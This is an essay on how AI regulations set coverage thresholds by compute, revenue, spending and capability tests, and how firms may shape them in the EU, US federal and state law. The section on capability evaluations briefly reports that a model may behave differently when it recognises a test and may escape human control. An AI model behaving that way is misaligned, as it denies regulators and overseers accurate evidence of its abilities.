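It is less clear whether the public lost. Models below the threshold in 2023 were weaker than GPT-4, and regulators had few staff to examine them. A tier for the largest models was defensible on those grounds, and researchers with no stake in Mistral were recommending something similar.

The relief was also temporary, because the threshold stayed at 10²⁵ operations while training runs grew. Mistral had won a threshold above its models at the time, but Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 exceeded it in July 2024, within about eight months of the deal. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold, according to the Epoch AI data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite.

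### Washington's reporting line

Executive Order 14110 set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Companies that trained a model above that threshold had to tell the government about the training, explain how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

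Pistillo and Villalobos found that no known model had exceeded the main American threshold of 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2024, more than a year after the order set it. About 20 known models exceeded the European threshold. The American order also required companies to report plans for models above its threshold, so it could still produce information before anyone finished training one.

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and set an interim threshold of 10²⁶. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept this threshold. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they planned to train a model above the threshold in the next six months, or to acquire a large enough computing cluster. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, and took comments until 11 October.

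It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Republican Party's platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. Also that month, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Trump and given AI policy as one of their reasons. The repeal matched what the investors wanted, but new presidents often cancel the orders of a predecessor from the other party, so it is weak evidence of the investors' influence.

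The executive order's legal form was more useful to a company that disliked the threshold than any gap in its counting rules. A president can cancel one in a day, without a vote or a public consultation. Ending the EU's threshold would take a new law or a formal act of the Commission that Parliament and the member states could block.

### How a fixed number erodes

A threshold can weaken without anyone changing it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability costs 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it costs

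10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ.

After 16 months, the compute needed to train an equally capable model has fallen by a factor of about 10.9, to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could then match a model that once met California's threshold with one that falls below even the EU's.

The actual decline may be slower for small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one such technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Someone working well below the threshold may therefore not get the full efficiency gain measured on the largest models, and 16 months could be too short.

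Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the erosion has already reached frontier models. He wrote that some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ advanced the state of the art, and that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent progress. Citing a clarification on social media, backslashN says the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out that compute doesn't explain why the models fall below the line. Kaplan's "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded it, as noted in the same discussion thread.

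In California, a model's training compute affects what its developer must report. Under SB 53, as the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must also report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The law only encourages developers to report such incidents for other models.

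A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore not require either kind of report, even if it were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, and if it has trained even one model above the threshold, it still counts as a frontier developer with other duties. But a company less interested in publishing could lawfully say nothing about such a model, and no one would have had to lobby for that result.

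Forecasters expect the number of models above each compute threshold to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI separately projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that its projections probably undercount models once a threshold is far below the frontier, because fewer models near that level are notable enough to include.

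As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more models. At the same time, it can miss models that would have been worrying when lawmakers chose the number, because training is becoming more efficient. A regulator could end up with hundreds of models on its list, many of them ordinary by then, while some dangerous ones stay off it. The forecasts may be too high, since they rely partly on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says were usually inflated for Claude models.

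Lawmakers could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, the developer with the biggest computers would then set the threshold for everyone. If it raised the record from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and the law would stop covering any model between the two, whether a rival's or the leader's own, even though the model was no safer than before.

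### Who may move the line

Experts have long expected thresholds to need revision. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal research institute's comments on a report commissioned by Governor Newsom, agreed that numerical thresholds were at particular risk of becoming obsolete. The laws and bills differ considerably in who may revise them.

| Instrument | Threshold | Who could change it | What happened |
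|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Still 10²⁵ in September 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | The Secretary of Commerce, or any president | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | A state agency, by annual regulation | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, earlier version | 10²⁶ | The attorney general, by regulation | Power removed before passage |
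| SB 53, as enacted | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after an annual report | First report due by 1 January 2027 |

California's legislative record contains unusually direct evidence of influence. *SB 1047* would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power in 2025, and the Assembly committee listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Department of Technology instead makes recommendations, which the legislature may ignore.

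The stated reason for the change is opposition to the bill, which is better evidence of firms' influence than a resemblance between a company's letter and a later draft. The committee named two business groups as opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

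The committee did not say which of them asked for this change, and some may have had a reasonable argument for it. Legislators often hesitate to let one official decide whom a law binds, and companies like to know whether it will bind them before they invest. But the public probably lost something, because training becomes several times more efficient each year and a threshold that only a new statute can change will usually be out of date.

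The EU gave its regulator more freedom. The Commission may amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A company whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission decides.

The Commission's guidelines use a separate, much lower compute figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose. A preliminary version from April 2025 set the figure at 10²² operations. Three months later, after a consultation that included industry, the final version raised it to 10²³. The change may have been a sensible correction, as the lower figure would have covered many small models, but it took many developers outside the rules for general-purpose models without a vote by Parliament.

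The direction of a change also doesn't show whose interest it serves. Officials might raise a threshold to spare harmless models, but they might also lower it because efficient training has made smaller runs dangerous, as Heim and Koessler point out. A developer slightly above the threshold could argue for raising it to escape regulation, while one far above could argue for lowering it to bring in competitors. It would help to know whether officials tested models between the old and new thresholds before making the change.

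California's review at least covers the right problems. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies when preparing its advice, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must also aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and others can verify. These criteria favour a plain count of operations over adjusted counts that would follow capability more closely.

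The governor's office has since proposed relying less on the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a statement from November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Companies would then have less reason to keep a model under 10²⁶ operations and more reason to try to influence the standards and tests. The legislature would have to enact most of these recommendations.

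## Who escapes through revenue tests and exemptions?

Early proponents of compute thresholds assumed that a high enough number would exempt small firms automatically. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But computing gets cheaper, so a small company may eventually be able to afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers have therefore added size tests based on revenue or spending.

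### "And" or "or"

If a law covers only developers that meet both a revenue test and a compute threshold, a developer can escape by staying below either one. Suppose six AI developers worldwide have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, five have revenue above $500 million, and four have done both. A law that requires both conditions would cover four developers, while a law that requires either would cover seven.

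The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* counts a developer above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations as large if, in the previous year, it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Because the compute threshold always applies, the amendment excludes companies such as supermarkets, which would be covered if either a large model or large revenue were enough.

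*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Governor Newsom's expert group, cautioned against customary measures of company size, such as headcount. Small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek had just shown, and a size test could also cover a huge company from another industry that was only trying out AI. The report also advised against relying on compute alone, except perhaps as an easy first filter. A law that applies only to companies meeting both a size test and a compute test leaves out the huge company unless it trains a frontier model, but it still exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

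Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the firm, rather than the model, should trigger regulation. They note that OpenAI's small o1-mini model could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some dangers also come from how a company behaves, such as guarding a powerful algorithm badly or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

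Under that rule, a small model such as o1-mini would be covered if its developer's total spending was above $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their trigger could cover too few developers if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer to that problem.

### California's two attempts

The spring 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model of similar capability. The amended bill covered only models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened the bill. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) found both conditions in the 3 July version.

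As Ball and Ramakrishnan say, the cost test answered the most common complaint about the bill, that it would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. But the test also made coverage depend on the hourly price of chips. A chip that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million, and the bill covers a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. If the price falls to $1.40, the run costs $97 million and the bill no longer covers an identical model.

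Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed a further round of changes to talks with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders. Calvin worked for an advocacy group that supported the bill, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate industry's part in the changes. CSIS reports that the final version set a separate $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuned models. This protected companies that adapt other people's models cheaply.

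Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

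The first of these reasons is an argument for a law that covers more developers, which OpenAI, Google and Meta were not asking for when they opposed the bill. The complaint about high-risk settings is closer to what industry wanted, since Microsoft and Google had made a similar argument in Brussels. The bill's opponents got the outcome they sought, but the veto message is only weak evidence that their arguments produced it.

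A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same fault he had found. In mid-2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added a $100 million revenue test to the bill's definition of a large developer, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The enacted law raised the figure to $500 million. A small, specialised model still falls below the compute threshold, and its developer will probably fall below the revenue threshold too.

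The committee's stated reason explains a $100 million threshold better than a $500 million one. Companies with revenue between those amounts gained most from the increase, and most people would not call them small start-ups. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups were demanding amendments that summer, but this does not show that any of them asked for the higher threshold.

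Anthropic, whose revenue is well above $500 million, welcomed the exemptions when it endorsed SB 53, saying that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. In the same statement it sought broader coverage, warning that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models and saying that regulators should have the power to update the rules.

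SB 53 applies its revenue test only to its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, although CSIS describes the test as a condition for all of the law's duties. A developer below the revenue threshold must still produce transparency and incident reports if it has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This lower tier of duties is the law's main protection against developers escaping regulation through the revenue test.

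### New York changes its test

The early text of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these. A later version exempted distilled models that cost less than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with the legislature before signing the bill in December 2025. The final text dropped the distillation provision and adopted California's $500 million revenue test.

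CSIS suggests that New York's legislators removed distillation because they realised that other techniques could produce small but powerful models. That may be so, but the change would be an odd response, since the law now covers fewer small models than before. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the bill's audit requirement, which legislators also dropped, but doesn't identify anyone who asked for the revenue test. New York may have wanted to match California, which would save developers from working with two definitions.

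Replacing a cost test with a revenue test also changes which developers escape regulation. A developer that spends $300 million on a training run and sells nothing would have met the cost test but doesn't meet the revenue test.

CSIS reports that a Michigan bill would apply to developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on all their models in the previous 12 months. The $100 million total would include the many experiments that often precede an inexpensive final run, as they seem to have done for DeepSeek's R1. The bill was still at an early stage in June 2026, and CSIS thinks that this provision could disappear.

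### A rich laboratory with no revenue

A hypothetical laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, spent $1.2 billion of it last year, and sells nothing. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which it uses only for its own research. It resembles Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on sale, though it has not disclosed the size of its training runs.

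The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have exempted this laboratory from the duties on frontier developers because the laboratory had no revenue. The draft defined a frontier developer as one that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had gross revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year. Even if the laboratory began selling in January and earned $1 billion by the summer, it would remain exempt until the next year.

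The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no revenue condition in its lowest tier. Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. Companies include their affiliates' revenue and spending, and check every month whether they meet the thresholds.

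| Rule | Size test | What the laboratory would owe |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Basic duties |
| June 2026 House draft | Revenue above $50 million, for any duty on frontier developers | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, for the second tier | Basic duties |
| Massachusetts amendment | AI revenue above $500 million or spending above $1 billion | Duties of a large developer |
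| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Spending above $1 billion | All duties |

The FRONTIER Act therefore closes only part of the gap. The laboratory meets the spending test for the second tier but has no revenue, and the bill requires both. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework, have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it, and register with the government. The laboratory would not have to do any of this. Its basic duties are to report critical safety incidents and to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so it has no transparency report to publish while it keeps the model to itself.

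The sponsors tightened the bill for rich laboratories without sales, but the new tiers relaxed it for much of the middle of the market. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $400 million on AI over three years would have been in the upper tier under the June draft, but was in the lowest by July. The June draft also required licensed outside assessors to examine developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Now they have to examine only the very large developers, probably a handful of companies.

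### What counts as spending

Revenue is fairly hard to disguise, because auditors and tax authorities already check it. Spending on AI is easier to argue about. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and only training counts as development under the FRONTIER Act. How the spending is divided will usually depend on the company's own records. Massachusetts has a similar difficulty with "AI-derived revenue", which a search company or an online retailer could calculate in several ways.

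Accounting rules can make a large purchase look small. If a laboratory buys chips for $1.5 billion and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show an expense of $900 million after three years, which is below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. The bill prevents this by counting amounts when a company pays or owes them, regardless of how its accounts treat them. A draft statute by Dean Ball counts expenditures that US accounting rules recognise, which might give a company more room to argue for the smaller figure.

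A developer could also split itself into several companies, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators already treat linked companies as one in banking and labour law, and because there are so few frontier firms that a sham would be obvious. But the FRONTIER Act defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Ball's draft avoids this by saying "directly or indirectly". A court would probably treat such a subsidiary as an affiliate anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue otherwise.

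### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models, but it exempts some open-source developers from part of its requirements. A developer that publishes a model's weights and design under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for the AI Office and for companies building on their models. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in training, well over the threshold above which the Act presumes such risk.

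GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other supporters of open development asked for lighter rules in a joint paper in July 2023. Some of them had commercial reasons, as did Mistral and Meta, which released open models. The exemption also benefits university researchers and volunteers, and the case for it is strongest for them. A research group that posts a model online earns nothing from it and has no compliance department, and anyone can examine the published weights. But developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The systemic risk threshold addresses this only as long as dangerous models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

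The exemption also gave companies a reason to argue about what "open" means. Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence with this kind of limit does not qualify, so Meta probably can't use the exemption even for its smaller Llama models. In this case, officials kept the definition narrow against the interests of a very large company.

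### Providers that classify themselves

Article 6(3) of the Act is more generous. It lets a provider exempt a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses by deciding that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's decision. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The provider records its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database, and can then sell it without waiting for approval.

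The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such exemption. The Council introduced one for outputs that were "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version of June 2023 would have required providers to notify an authority, which had three months to object, but the final law left out this objection period. More than 100 civil society organisations had blamed the exemption on industry lobbying and urged negotiators to remove it. Industry associations did want a narrower high-risk category, and OpenAI had asked for a related exemption based on a provider's own assessments. But several governments also thought the high-risk list was too broad, so the companies might have got what they wanted without lobbying.

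There is a good argument for some exemption. Without one, a program that converts scanned job applications into a standard format would need the same risk management and paperwork as one that ranks the applicants. A large software company could absorb the cost, but a firm of five people might drop the product.

The provider makes the first decision about whether it is exempt, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Bommasani and colleagues warn that such rules can fail through "null compliance", in which hardly anyone complies and outsiders cannot tell who should have. They cite New York City's law on automated hiring tools, under which employers judged for themselves whether they had to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from 18. Europe's register makes this less likely, because a provider that exempts itself has to leave a record.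 If authorities have enough staff to check these records, they can ask for the provider's reasoning, reclassify the system and impose a fine.

### Do size tests favour incumbents?

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits but applies only to the very largest developers, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed it. Stigler's theory seems to predict that they would oppose it, because incumbents should want rules that cost their rivals more than themselves, and size tests put the cost on the largest firms. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill along with other trade groups, although most start-ups would have no obligations under it.

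Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies do not expect the audits to cost them much. In its statement on SB 53, Anthropic gave the further reason that competitors could no longer gain by disclosing less. This could well give Anthropic an advantage, but only over other large developers, since small ones are exempt. Start-ups may object because they hope to outgrow the exemption or expect later laws to lower the threshold.

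Size tests most benefit well-funded challengers, such as a laboratory without revenue or, in California, a developer that earns $400 million a year. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. On those figures, SB 53's heaviest duties would have applied to those two companies but not to Anthropic, which had supported the law. Anthropic has nonetheless published a compliance framework under SB 53.

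This record therefore contains little evidence that size tests protect incumbents from start-ups. The more serious problem is that these tests can exempt a company that is as capable as the incumbents and has fewer customers watching it.

### How well they resist influence

Firms can easily shape the definition of a revenue test. There is no technical reason to set the threshold at $500 million rather than $100 million, so legislators have little basis for refusing a request to raise it. An exemption for open models is somewhat harder to shape, provided that a regulator decides which licences qualify.

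The main strength of a revenue test is that revenue is relatively easy to measure. Spending tests are weaker because companies must decide how to allocate their costs, and Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act is weaker still because providers apply a broad standard to their own products. A size test is also an exemption, so a developer that falls below the threshold doesn't need to lobby for another one. The best remedy so far is a lowest tier of obligations with no size test, which SB 53 has and the June House draft lacked.

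Later revision matters less for a revenue test set at a fixed sum than for a compute threshold. As the industry grows, more developers will pass $500 million, so the test tends to cover more firms without revision. But under most of these laws, a developer must pass the compute threshold first. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a capability-based definition instead, in consultation with the private sector. This approach would keep up with the technology better but would also give developers a regular opportunity to influence who is covered.

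The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. The official must review them at least every two years and take more efficient algorithms into account, but cannot lower the compute threshold in response, even though greater efficiency is a reason to do so. A developer could lobby the department for a higher threshold, while anyone who wanted a lower one would have to persuade Congress.

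## Who controls the test when a capability evaluation is the trigger?

Compute and revenue are imperfect proxies for danger. A capability evaluation tests for the dangerous ability itself, so a law based on one could cover a small model that can shut down a power grid and leave out an enormous one that can't. But at present the developer usually writes the test, runs it and decides what the score means.

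None of the laws described so far uses a test result as its only trigger. In Europe, training compute normally brings a developer under the heavier duties. The model's test results then affect which precautions the developer has to take and whether it should release the model.

### From a risk to a legal duty

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would make developers add security measures to any model that can attack software. It must first decide which risks to test for, and developers have an advantage at this stage because they see their own unreleased models months before anyone else. A developer may already know that its next model is far better at manipulating people than at hacking. Unless a law requires disclosure, it needn't tell the officials who are choosing the risks.

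Officials then need tasks, so they might collect 20 programs, each with a hidden flaw, and ask the model to break into them. The developer knows whether the model's training data contained the answers, which would inflate the score, and which kinds of program its models tend to fail on. If it helps write the test, it can suggest more programs of those kinds.

The law also needs to set a score that triggers the duty, such as breaking into at least half of the programs. Nobody knows whether the danger begins at 50%, 30% or 70%, so officials have little basis for rejecting a different figure that a company proposes. A developer with years of private scores can roughly predict its next model's score and argue for a threshold just above it.

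Then someone has to elicit the model's ability. Imagine that the model has a 20% chance of breaking into any of the 20 programs on a single attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If the tester allows *k* attempts and counts the best one, the expected score is

1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Test conditions | Expected score | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 20% | No |
| Three attempts, no tools | 49% | No |
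| Four attempts, no tools | 59% | Yes |
| One attempt, with software that raises the success rate to 55% | 55% | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. Real attempts are less independent than these figures assume, since a model will fail on some programs however many times it tries, but the legal result can still depend on a fourth attempt that the developer has no reason to allow. Even with four attempts, the model has about a 15% chance of breaking into fewer than ten programs by luck. A developer that ran the whole test three times and reported only the lowest score would have nearly a 40% chance of avoiding the duty.

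The number of attempts a test should allow a model depends on the danger. A hacker can keep trying and will know when a break-in works, so it makes sense to count the best of several attempts. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may be unable to tell which of four answers is correct, so a single attempt may be the fairer test.

Finally, someone has to interpret the score. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can say that real networks have defenders and the practice programs had none, which may well be true. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, lists this among the limitations of its own assessment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether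 AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on the existing tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them, and a regulator, unlike the developer, generally doesn't know what the training rewarded.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU tried to settle some of these questions in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session in September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text came out in July 2025.

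The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The second draft separated the risks that every signatory had to assess from optional ones, and kept discrimination on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft then sent papers to member states asking for it to become optional. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the two companies used identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft made discrimination optional. Providers would have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and they would largely judge that for themselves.

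This is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's white paper, because the request was narrow and the drafters granted it in the next draft. The identical wording suggests the two companies coordinated, or perhaps that both copied a trade association, but it doesn't show that the drafters found the companies persuasive. The drafters also had a legal reason to make the change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most capable models, and much weaker models also produce biased output. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed with that reading. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and that one of the Act's recitals mentions harmful bias.

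The drafters were also under political pressure. The US government sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code, and the commissioner responsible for technology had promised that it would create no extra burden. Industry probably contributed to the change, though it is hard to say how much.

In the final text, discrimination stayed off the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The four risks on the list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, objected that the draft kept two of the most problematic risk categories while weakening transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

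Companies had less success opposing outside evaluation. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, complained that the second draft's compulsory third-party assessments could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. Opponents had a reasonable legal argument, because Recital 114 of the Act allows either internal or external testing. The third draft still called for companies to use independent outside experts, according to techUK (2025), a British trade association. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome".

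The final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluation but added exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is at least as safe, in that respect, as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without one if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody. There are few qualified evaluators, so this second exception could be important.

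Companies may have had less success preventing outside testing than changing the list of risks because they cared more about other things, rather than because testing is harder to prevent. Someone at a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

### Who was in the room

Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody sent them the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit written questions beforehand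 and vote for the ones they liked, and they couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The comment period was also short. The chairs published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March and asked for written comments by 30 March. Nineteen days is manageable for a company with a large policy department, but much less so for a charity where one person follows the whole process.

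Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber them. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is difficult to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The workshops are easier to defend than his claim, since only the providers could explain how their tests work. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

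Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, make a more serious allegation about the last few weeks of drafting. They say the Commission met bilaterally with a few leading US companies and showed the latest text only to them. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year, so he may have been well informed, but their opinion piece cites no documents for the claim. If they are right, those companies could comment on late changes that nobody else knew about.

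The two campaign groups also criticized the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One consultancy, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. It is unclear what became of the complaint.

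Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A biased summary could affect what the drafters noticed, but nobody has pointed to a clause that changed because of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem.

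### Signatures and enforcement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the Code was voluntary, so companies could demand concessions in return for signing. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies, so officials had to offer them enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was conceding too much. It could adopt the Code without the companies' agreement, and a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that its own methods work equally well.

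The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, fine a provider and, in some circumstances, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It seems to have made no public enforcement decision in the first four months. Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell how closely it will examine a developer's tests, or whether it will accept a claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

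### Thresholds that developers write

The Code leaves one of the most important choices to the companies. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and its own criteria for accepting a risk. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office, but it makes the first proposal. This approach comes largely from the developers' voluntary safety frameworks, which already tied stricter precautions to stated levels of capability.

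Developers can revise these frameworks whenever they like. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic announced new thresholds for automating AI research and for helping with novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In the same revision, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

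Nathan Calvin, cited earlier on SB 1047's amendments, has criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. He also objected that the company's separate legal compliance framework contains nothing binding about models it uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

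Amodei has a point, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger badly now that the technology has changed so much. A revision can make a framework stricter or more accurate. But a company can also rewrite a threshold just as one of its models approaches it, and outsiders would struggle to tell why. The EU's Code offers some protection, because signatories must still assess harmful manipulation even if they drop persuasion from their own frameworks.

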